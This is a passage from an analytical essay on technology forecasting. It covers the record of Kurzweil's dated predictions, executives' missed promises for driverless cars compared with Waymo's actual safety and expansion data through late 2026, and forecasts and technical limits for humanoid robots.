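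Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, made a related objection in 2011, which Wladawsky-Berger summarises. Allen argued that the singularity would need much better software, which would in turn need a deep scientific understanding of the mind. That understanding does not grow exponentially, because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. Allen called this effect the "complexity brake". He expected people to still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

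Allen was right that nobody would soon understand the brain well enough to copy it. AI companies went ahead without that understanding and trained large neural networks on huge amounts of text. The networks developed abilities that nobody had designed and that researchers still only partly understand. Kurzweil had mentioned a similar approach in 2001, when he wrote that people would train massively parallel neural networks to understand language and then have computers read all the world's literature, but he considered it less promising than copying the brain.

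### When exponentials flatten

Exponential growth that depends on a limited resource has to stop, as it did when rabbits introduced to Australia ran short of food and space. Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-shaped curve, and he predicted in 2001 that Moore's law would end by 2019. But he argues that a new technology takes over when the old one nears its limit. This had happened four times in computing, as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to come next.

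Four successful handovers are decent evidence that a fifth could happen, but they do not show that it would come on time or bring the same rate of growth. Dan Luu, a programmer who reviewed the records of well-known futurists in 2022, argues that Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored what was producing it. Engineers in the late 1990s briefly beat their industry's targets, which made growth appear to accelerate, but they generally expected this to be temporary. They also knew that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed. Luu says universities were teaching this to undergraduates at the time.

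Kurzweil's hardware forecast was too high. His curve put the computing available for $1,000 in 2023 at about 10^16 calculations per second, but his own later data put it about a hundred times lower, according to the newsletter article *Halfway to the Singularity*. The article estimates that $1,000 might buy 10^19 at most by 2045, and more likely 10^15 to 10^16. Even the highest figure is ten million times less than the 10^26 that his singularity calculation requires.

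### Kurzweil's record

Few futurists have made as many dated predictions as Kurzweil. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. The first two dates have passed, and several people have graded the predictions for those years, with very different results.

| Who marked the predictions | Year they were for | Number of statements | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
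| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 1% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| A second group of volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 12% | 52% |
| Luu | Various, up to 2019 | 59 | 7% | 93% |

The rows do not all count predictions the same way. Kurzweil's "right" includes predictions he called "essentially correct", by which he meant they would come true within a few years. The volunteers' figures for 2009 combine "true" with "weakly true" and "false" with "weakly false", but the 2019 row counts only "true" and "false" verdicts.

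Kurzweil first judged 102 of the chapter's 108 predictions correct, 89 entirely and 13 essentially, according to the science journalist John Rennie in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010). In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil divided the same chapter into 147 predictions and judged 127 correct or essentially correct.

Kurzweil's high scores depend on how he interprets his own predictions. He predicted that people in 2009 would commonly have computers embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves. He counted displays that project images onto the eye because a few such devices existed, noting that he had never said they would be common. He also counted three-dimensional chips as in common use, though Rennie cites a market survey's forecast that they would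 make up only about 6% of the semiconductor market outside memory even by 2015. *Kurzweil's predictions*, a blog post on the same record, found that he had interpreted nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour.

In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who also analysed the collection of AI predictions discussed earlier, had nine volunteers judge Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a five-point scale from "true" to "false". A separate group, recruited through a volunteering website, graded them more harshly. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but a very poor judge of his own accuracy. A 30% success rate would be bad for yes-or-no questions, but most random claims this specific about the world ten years ahead would fail.

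Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019, and the results were much worse. The volunteers agreed unanimously on only five of the 105 statements, and judged all five false. Predictions about virtual reality did especially badly.

Luu found that the 12% figure, which is the share of all individual verdicts that were "true", does not show how many predictions came true, because the volunteers skipped statements as they pleased. If each statement's marks are averaged, only 3 of the 105 statements round to "true", and 32 are clearly false.

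Luu's own marking used a Wikipedia list that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as proof of 86% accuracy. Luu found 4 of 59 predictions correct, or 7 of 62 with more generous rules for what to include. Luu marked strictly, failing any statement that was false in part, and so rejected "massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" for 2019, although neural networks clearly were. A fairer marker would probably give Kurzweil more than 7%. More importantly, Luu found that the successful predictions tended to be safe ones, such as continued use of cochlear implants, which did not depend on the law of accelerating returns.

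When Kurzweil was wrong, he usually expected things too soon. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. Luu puts the actual rate at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for passing one year per year to 2029.

A reader could try to correct for this. If his dates run about ten years early, human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039. If everything takes twice as long as he thinks, the thirty years from 1999 become sixty, and the date moves to 2059. But a correction based on his whole record may be too large for AI, because his errors vary by field. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that Kurzweil had greatly overestimated changes in hardware and biology, while many of his software predictions, such as speech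 transcription and live translation, had recently come true.

### Why 2029 no longer looks extreme

Kurzweil has barely changed his date for human-level AI. In the 1995 speech, he imagined people in 2020 expecting it by 2030, and he predicted 2029 in his 1999 and 2005 books. In 2010 Rennie reported that neuroscientists and AI researchers thought this highly unrealistic, because nobody had more than a vague idea of how to reverse-engineer a brain.

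Other forecasters have since moved much closer to Kurzweil's date of 2029, as the fall in the Metaculus estimate since 2020 shows. They moved because of what language models could do, and few of them cite his law of accelerating returns. Many AI researchers gave much later dates when last surveyed, but 2029 is within the range that serious forecasters discuss.

This agreement does not yet show that Kurzweil was right, since 2029 has not come and the other forecasters may be wrong too. If human-level AI does arrive that year, he will deserve credit for holding to an unpopular date for thirty years. Nobody could say that admirers had picked the prediction out afterwards from his many others, because it was always his best-known claim.

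It would be weaker evidence for the law of accelerating returns. Two of the steps that led him to 2029 have failed: $1,000 did not buy as much computing by 2023 as he estimated a brain performs, and researchers did not copy the brain. AI companies made up for the slower fall in prices largely by spending far more money. The date was also less unusual than it seemed. The median forecast in AI Impacts' cleaned collection of public predictions was thirty years ahead, so a forecaster with no model might well have said 2029 in 1999.

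His reasoning holds up in a looser form. Kurzweil expected that cheaper computing would let somebody find a way to build human-level AI, even if he was wrong about the method. His critics in 2010 saw that his preferred method was nowhere near ready and wrongly concluded that AI was nowhere near ready either.

Whether Kurzweil is right may depend on how his forecast is worded. He has a $20,000 bet with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, and that test involves only written conversation. He has also said that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Taken literally, that includes physical jobs such as plumbing and nursing, though in 1995 he expected machines to match the human body later than the human mind.

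## Driverless cars

Driving is a physical job that most adults can learn in a few months, and in the 2010s several companies announced dates by which machines would do it. Most of those dates have passed. The people who set the dates, unlike Simon or Kurzweil, controlled the budgets and the engineers. Driverless cars now carry passengers in some cities, so their delay can be measured and explained.

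### The promises

Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 and later turned it into a separate company, Waymo, which Google's parent Alphabet still controls. The best-known promises came from Google and four other companies.

| Who and when | Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | 2017 | Waymo opened a driverless service near Phoenix in 2020 |
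| Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| Ford, 2016 | Mass-produced cars with no steering wheel would work as taxis | 2021 | Ford never launched them, and its self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides would be in self-driving cars | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving division that year |
| General Motors' Cruise, 2017 | Driverless taxis would run in big cities | 2019 | Cruise began charging for rides in San Francisco in 2022, and General Motors closed the service in 2024 |
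| Tesla, 2019 | More than a million Teslas would work as driverless taxis | 2020 | Tesla started in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in each |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a chart of twenty such predictions by executives. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, reports that eighteen have come due and none of those came true on time. He adds that none has come true since, though his definition of driverless is strict.

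Google and Cruise came closest to meeting their forecasts. Google's service took eight years instead of the predicted five, and Cruise's took nearly five instead of two. Each service at first covered only part of one metropolitan area.

### Why 99% was not nearly finished

A driverless car can look almost ready long before it is. Suppose a car makes one serious mistake every 100 miles on average. About 90% of ten-mile demonstration rides will have no serious mistakes, and most passengers will be impressed.

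Human drivers set a much higher standard. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives US rates of one reported crash about every 530,000 miles, one reported injury every 1.3 million and one death every 92 million. If every serious mistake led to a crash, the car in the example would have to make such mistakes more than 5,000 times less often to match human drivers.

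Rare mistakes also take longer to find. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by 2015. A problem that arises every 100 miles would have occurred about 13,000 times, and one that arises every million miles perhaps once.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 caused a rarer kind of problem for Waymo's driverless cars. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that this is right. The procedure had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals in a day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked the junctions. An unsure human driver holds up only one junction, but the cars got stuck all over the city at once because they all run the same software and rely on the same staff.

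### How many miles would prove a car safe

Deaths are so rare that even a very safe car needs an enormous test. If a car's true death rate is F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below F, the car must drive without a death until that chance has fallen to 5%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F).

The road safety agency NHTSA estimates in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) that there were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles in 2025. At that rate, the formula gives about 272 million miles. Kalra and Paddock got 275 million from the 2013 rate. They calculated that 100 cars, compared with the 55 Google had at the time, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

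By June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the required distance. But the formula allows no deaths, whoever is at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. One death raises the required distance to about 431 million miles, and two raise it to about 572 million. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 272 million miles. The national rate is also a rough standard for a service that drives mostly on city streets. Waymo publishes no separate result for deaths because it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant one.

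Smaller improvements take far longer to prove. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a car's true death rate is 20% below the human one, showing the difference would take about 5 billion miles, or 225 years for their 100 cars. In March 2026 Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week, and at that pace it would need about 24 years.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher writing on a mailing list objects that this calculation ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build one without many precautions, so test driving should be judged by how much confidence it adds to what engineers already had. The criticism is fair, and simulations and track tests do provide some evidence of safety. But the researcher also warns that companies still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

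### Remote help, permits and money

Waymo's cars can get help from a person in a control centre, who looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a way round an obstacle. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that robotaxis (driverless taxis) were believed to need this help every few miles. The figures Waymo must give the California regulator suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote help in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides or one every 206 miles. Brooks could still be partly right if the count excludes help given to moving cars.

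This matters because the economic case for a driverless taxi was that nobody would have to pay a driver. Brooks, in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether such services make money. Waymo's rate per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so remote help is growing in step with the miles driven. Waymo also pays gig workers about $20 a time for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open.

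Companies also need permission to operate, and they can lose it or give it up after an accident. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had just hit, and Cruise was not fully open about what had happened. General Motors suspended the service and later shut it down. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents and began returning them at the end of July. In August the California regulator approved a large expansion of Waymo's service to 18 counties, which the company said it would carry out gradually.

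Alphabet's division for experimental businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Waymo raised $16 billion from investors in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Every additional taxi needs expensive sensors, a place to charge and someone to clean it. A taxi earns nothing while empty, and in California 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second.

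### The services in late 2026

Waymo operated in five American cities at the end of 2025. Liberal.gr's *Waymo*, a Greek news report, counted ten in March 2026. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) counted 14 in September, after Waymo opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and Infobae counted 15 at the end of October. Waymo also plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore.

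Waymo's paid rides grew from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, doubling in less than seven months on average. Growth in California has since been slower. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April. The service is still tiny compared with those that use human drivers. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or 900 for every Waymo ride.

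No other American company is close. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, but Brooks wrote in August 2026 that its San Francisco service was still not really open to the public. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in October 2025 that the company would have 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year. A month later, he said the fleet of 30 would double. Tesla also missed its target of opening in six more cities by the end of 2025. According to Brooks, all of its taxis still had an employee in a front seat or in a car following them as of August 2026.

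In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported more than 250,000 driverless rides in its best week of October 2025, a number similar to Waymo's at the time. Its rivals Pony.ai and WeRide also run paid services, though not in the United States.

### The crash record

Several groups have compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two peer-reviewed studies by Waymo researchers, the first of which is in the table. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. The most independent comparison is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers.

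| Study | Driverless miles | Result compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | 7.1 million | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer crashes with injuries |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer claims for property damage, 92% fewer for injury |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 82% fewer crashes with injuries, 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths |

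The studies all found that Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Newer vehicles don't fully explain the difference, since the insurance study found nearly the same reductions against human drivers in recent models. Waymo has almost eliminated some types of crash. In its own data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against 169, probably because a careful driver can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

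The results for single cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers have, while IIHS found only 35% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. The gap is partly because Waymo counts only crashes with injuries. Waymo also gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, which raises the human crash rate used for comparison. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

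Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its main cities get little snow, so the results may not hold in winter in a city like Minneapolis. Nobody can make a similar comparison for Tesla or Zoox, because American rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018, when many executives still expected robotaxis within three years, Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to mark them every year until 2050. In his labels, "NET 2028" means "no earlier than 2028", "BY 2031" means that something will have happened by then, and "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050. Each year he marks the dates that have come due as accurate, too optimistic or too pessimistic.

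Fixed dates and public marking make it hard for a forecaster to forget his mistakes, but a NET ("no earlier than") prediction can fail only if the event comes early. A forecaster could keep a perfect score for decades by writing "NET 2100" beside every invention, but the predictions would be uninformative. Only one of the 18 predictions in Brooks's table on cars has a BY date. He expected a major city to ban parking and human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031, and he now says that this prediction is in grave danger of missing the later date.

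His better predictions were correct and close to the actual dates. He predicted that robotaxis would operate in ten major American cities no earlier than 2025, and Waymo reached ten in early 2026. He had also expected owners to drive the same cars themselves at other times, which has not happened. The executives had expected much larger services to be running several years earlier.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, published in August 2026, Brooks judged several of his predictions before their dates had arrived. One was that robotaxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He expected Waymo to expand from five cities to ten during 2026, so reaching 50 would require a fivefold increase in 2027, which he thought impossible.

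Waymo was already in more than ten cities when Brooks wrote that, and by the end of October it was in 15. To prove him wrong, it would need a little over three times as many within 14 months. If it keeps adding about one city a month, it will be in 29 at the end of 2027, and Brooks will be right, but by a smaller margin than he thought. The result may also depend on how he counts cities, because Waymo's Phoenix service covers parts of Mesa, Chandler and Scottsdale, which are also among the 100 biggest.

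A bigger dispute is whether these cars are driverless at all. Brooks says that in 2018 everyone took "driverless" to mean that no human would intervene, even remotely. Waymo replies that its remote staff only give the car extra information, and that an outside audit found the cars autonomous by the industry's standards. IIHS also places them at Level 4 on the usual scale, meaning they do all the driving without human supervision under certain conditions.

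Brooks has a point about cost, since remote staff have to be paid. But a passenger who rides across San Francisco in a car with nobody at the wheel has taken a driverless taxi in the ordinary sense. By that standard, he was clearly wrong to predict that no major American city would have a robotaxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service has looked and felt like one since 2024. In August he agreed to count remotely assisted cars in his prediction about 50 cities, which made it easier to refute. He did not apply the same rule to the 2032 prediction, which he still lists as open.

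### From demonstration to wide use

Google's project took eleven years to launch a public driverless service and another six to expand it to 15 cities. The launch took so long because, as in early machine translation, the problems left until last were the hardest. The expansion was slow mostly for other reasons, such as the need for vehicles, permits and local staff. A forecaster who sees an impressive demonstration should therefore ask how often the system fails and what has to be built before many people can use it.

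Waymo can copy its driving software to every car in its fleet overnight, as it did with an update after the San Francisco power cut, but each extra ride still needs a car. AI that does desk work needs only computing power, so a company can offer a new model to millions of customers on the day it is released.

Mistakes also do less harm in many kinds of desk work. A taxi that completed half its trips would be useless, but METR's headline measure of AI ability uses a 50% success rate. That is reasonable for programming, where a person or another program can test the code and throw away what fails. The record of driverless cars is therefore weak evidence against forecasts that AI will soon automate software work or parts of AI research. It is better evidence against early dates for AI that works unsupervised where an error can kill someone or go unnoticed for months, as in prescribing drugs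 or running a power grid. Developers in those fields would face the same problem of rare situations, and regulators could reasonably demand evidence that takes years to collect.

Fast copying also spreads faults quickly. If a million copies of one model are doing the same job, an unusual event that confuses one may confuse them all, as happened to Waymo's cars during the power cut.

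## Robots for general physical work

Several companies want to sell a robot that could do most manual jobs, whereas a driverless car does only one, on mapped and marked roads. Many of these companies are building humanoids, robots with a roughly human shape, so that the machines can use the same tools, doors and stairs as people. As with driverless taxis, the most optimistic forecasts come from the people selling the product.

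### How many by 2040

Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a humanoid called Optimus, has given the highest figure. In October 2024 he said there would be at least 10 billion humanoids by 2040, more than one for every person now alive, priced at $20,000 to $25,000 (Saba and Makary, 2024, *Elon Musk*, Reuters). Nine months earlier he had agreed with a forecast of one billion in the 2040s (Evans, 2024, *Elon Musk Backs Prediction of 1 Billion Humanoid Robots by 2040*). The investor Vinod Khosla, quoted in *MetaTrend Robotics* (2024), thinks there could be a billion two-legged robots by 2040.

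Banks and market researchers expect slower growth. Bank of America forecasts 3 billion humanoids by 2060, according to Fortune (2026). The market research firm IDC (2026) expects makers to ship just over 510,000 worldwide in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects sales of 446,000 in China that year, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

All of these forecasters gain if people believe in a large market. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk has increasingly tied Tesla's long-term value to Optimus and self-driving. Banks earn fees when robot makers sell shares, and research firms sell reports to the industry. *MetaTrend Robotics* lists estimates of the potential market that span a 600-fold range, from $38 billion (Goldman Sachs) to $24 trillion (the fund manager ARK Invest), though the two may not refer to the same year.

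If manufacturers shipped 500,000 robots in 2030 and doubled their output every year after that, they would have shipped about a billion in total by the end of 2040, including 512 million that year. To reach Musk's 10 billion by then from the same starting point, output would have to grow about 2.6-fold every year, to about 6 billion robots in 2040.

Shipments are now growing even faster than that, but from a tiny base. Rodney Brooks points to another complex technology, SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. Its launches grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he considers a very high rate to sustain. If robot output grew at that rate from 2030, makers would add about 44 million robots by the end of 2040. That would be a large industry, but most homes would still not have a robot.

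### How robots learn from examples

Traditional factory robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, so they need every part to be in its expected place. Many developers now train a neural network called a vision-language-action model, which works roughly like this:

1. Cameras photograph the scene, and a person gives an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. The network turns the images and the words into lists of numbers, much as a language model does with text.
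3. From these numbers and the positions of the robot's joints, it calculates the next short series of movements.
4. The motors carry out the movements, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

Developers usually start with a network that has already learned from images and text on the internet, so it can recognise a cup before it has controlled an arm. They then train it on demonstrations. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, Brooks quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who describes how an operator steers the robot by moving a second copy of it, or with a headset and controllers, and performs the same activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. The network learns to imitate the recordings. Robots trained this way can fold towels, which was very hard to program because a towel can crumple in countless ways.

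Demonstrations are slow to collect, so companies look for data they can gather faster. Tesla has had workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold shirts and pick things up, and Figure, another American robot maker, also trains on video of people. Developers also use simulation, in which thousands of virtual robots learn at once by trial and error. The developers vary the simulated friction and weight so that the skills will still work on a real robot. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that newer systems add a "world model", a network that predicts how the scene will change, to help with long tasks.

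An unfamiliar home is a harder test for a robot than a laboratory. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence trained a model, π0.5, on data that included recordings from about 100 homes, then used it to control two-armed wheeled robots as they tidied kitchens and bedrooms in other homes. The robots could put dishes in a sink or make a bed, though they still made mistakes and had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles. Results improved as the number of homes in the training data rose, which is the best reason to think that more data will help.

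The hardware is also getting cheaper. *MetaTrend Robotics* cites Morgan Stanley's unit cost of $250,000 in 2024, while Bank of America estimates $35,000 for a factory humanoid in 2026. The two banks may have estimated costs for different machines, so the true fall is probably smaller. At $35,000, a robot that works 4,000 hours a year for three years costs about $3 an hour, before repairs, electricity and supervision. If it wears out after a month, it costs about $105 an hour.

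### Moravec's paradox and the sense of touch

Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that adult reasoning is easier for computers than the physical skills of a small child, which became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that seeing and moving feel effortless because they evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while the ability to do algebra has had very little time to evolve. Holson has proposed fifteen tasks for humanoid robots, all of which any eight-year-old can do. They include hanging up a dress shirt that has a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

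Brooks argued in September 2025 that today's humanoids will not learn such skills, however much money companies spend on training them. He accepts that neural networks have had great success with speech, images and text. But in each case engineers had already developed good ways to record and transmit the signal so that people could hear, see or read it somewhere else. The networks' training data therefore contained the information a person needs. Nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch.

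Human hands rely heavily on touch. Each hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A robot that learns from video gets no information about touch. Holson estimates that robots trained on demonstrations are accurate only to within 1 to 3 centimetres.

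Brooks also thinks developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. The robots' networks map current sensor readings to immediate motor commands, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch, as when they feel for keys in a bag. He concluded that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and he has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs.

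The best reply to Brooks is the success of language models. Many researchers thought a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to, and Brooks admits that the success of training on text alone surprised him. One of his readers suggested that enough video might similarly teach robots to use their hands, but added that the internet has no comparable supply of data on dexterity. Another pointed out that a robot could use senses people lack, such as infrared or ultrasound. Brooks answered that he was arguing only against relying on ordinary cameras. That narrows his claim considerably, because a company could accept it and add touch sensors.

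Researchers have begun to collect data on touch. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology fixed a robot hand to a glove, about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own hand and parallel to it. The wearer's fingers control the robot's fingers, and the wearer feels some of the force at the robot's joints. Sensors in the robot's fingers and palm record what they touch. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data, though still far from the full human sense of touch. The match experiment also supports both sides, since the woman lit the match but still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

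Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to robot makers, took the opposite view in March 2025, calling useful humanoids a "few-years-away problem", Scientific American reported. The disagreement is partly about what counts as useful. Suction grippers have become much better at picking goods from jumbled piles, so a robot may be useful in a warehouse years before any robot can dress a patient.

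### Falls and worn-out fingers

A walking humanoid balances by pumping energy into its legs through powerful motors. If it falls, the legs can swing fast enough to injure someone. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by 8, and Brooks estimates that the energy in its movements rises at least as much. In a simple topple the mass also falls twice as far, so the energy is 16 times as great. Videos of small humanoids that seem harmless are therefore poor evidence that full-sized ones are safe. Brooks advises people to stay 3 metres away from a full-sized robot when it walks.

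The emergency stop button required on industrial robots does not solve this, because cutting the power may make a balancing robot fall over. For now, companies can keep the robots in enclosures away from staff. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from the robot maker Agility Robotics, called 24 months, which would be late 2027, a conservative estimate for when an industrial humanoid will be safe enough to leave its enclosure. Enclosed robots may be useful in factories, but they cannot do work that involves physical contact with people, such as helping an old person out of bed.

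Paid work also demands far more repetitions than a demonstration. A robot that picks up an item every ten seconds makes 2,880 attempts in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds 99% of the time, somebody has to deal with about 29 failures. Most of them will do less harm than a car crash, so a warehouse robot need not be as reliable as a driverless taxi. But the cost of the failures can easily use up the savings in wages.

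Robots for general physical work also have to be durable. Musk said in October 2026 that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). The hand is the main difficulty, because its fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet survive constant rubbing, and they do not heal. Robots with simpler designs can last. One Sawyer, a legless robot made by Brooks's former company, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory.

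### What humanoids do in late 2026

Counterpoint Research counted just over 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. Another firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted about 19,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body gave a figure of more than 40,000 for China alone. The counts differ partly because there is no agreed definition of a humanoid. The market leader, Agibot, includes robots on wheels, which its rival Unitree says are not humanoids, according to El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026).

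Most of the robots do not do manual work. El Diario Web gives Counterpoint's breakdown of their uses:

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and shows | 33.6% |
| Research and producing training data | 27% |
| Guiding people in public places | 19% |
| Manufacturing | 12.8% |
| Logistics | 4.9% |

Manufacturing and logistics together account for about 3,900 robots, many of them in trials. Smart Analytics Global reports that "industrial and commercial applications" made up more than 70% of shipments. Counterpoint's figures also add up to 70% if "commercial" includes shows and guiding, so the two sources may not conflict.

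Agibot has placed groups of its wheeled G2 robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. This fits another of Brooks's forecasts, that humanoids would soon get wheels and people would still call them humanoids.

The shipment figures do not separate robots that work alone from those a person controls. Brooks wrote in January 2026 that people were remotely operating the robots in every live demonstration of handling objects, and that all the companies planning to put robots in customers' homes planned to use remote operators. These robots depend on people much more than Waymo's cars do, because the operator may control every movement, so the customer is still paying for a person's time.

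### The predictions that have come due

Musk has made the most dated promises, and he has missed the ones that have come due.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, April 2024 | Optimus would perform tasks in Tesla's factory | End of 2024 | A few simple tasks, but no useful work by January 2026 |
| Musk, April 2024 | Optimus could be ready for sale | End of 2025 at the earliest | Missed; now around the end of 2027 |
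| Musk, June 2024 | A thousand or more would work in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Missed |
| Musk, July 2024 | Tesla would "hopefully" make large numbers for other companies | 2026 | Almost certain to miss |
| Morgan Stanley | Makers would sell 28,000 humanoids in China | 2026 | Probably much too low |
| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory robot would carry a parcel from a van into a house before this date | 2025 | Correct |
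| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory robot would find its way around almost any American home before this date | 2026 | Correct |

Reuters' *Tesla to have humanoid robots for internal use next year, says Musk* (2024) reports Musk's April and July promises. In January 2026 Musk admitted that no Optimus robot was doing useful work at Tesla, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla*. In April 2024 the earliest promised sale was 20 months away. Thirty months later, in October 2026, the first outside delivery was still about 14 months away.

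Tesla started producing robots on a high-volume line in California in October, but Tesla Mag's *Optimus* points out that the company's official documents do not give the number built.

Forecasters have underestimated how many humanoid robots people would buy, but they have also expected the robots to become useful too soon. Halfway through 2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for that year's shipments in China from 28,000 to 50,000 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). Counterpoint predicted in January that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of the humanoids installed in 2027 (Bug, *Globalne instalacije humanoidnih robota dosegle su 16.000 jedinica*). Manufacturing and logistics accounted for about 18% in the first half of 2026, so the share would have to rise very quickly for that prediction to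 come true.

Brooks's correct predictions are again of the safer "no earlier than" kind. He also says he was too optimistic in hoping to see a parcel-carrying robot in a laboratory by now, an admission his rules don't require. His riskier prediction is that dexterous hands will be generally available between 2030 and 2040. He added "I hope" to the later date, and has since predicted that the hands robots use in practice will still be "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. Both predictions can come true only if dexterous hands arrive in the last few years of the 2030s or if "dexterous" means much less capable than human.

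### Whether AGI would shorten the wait

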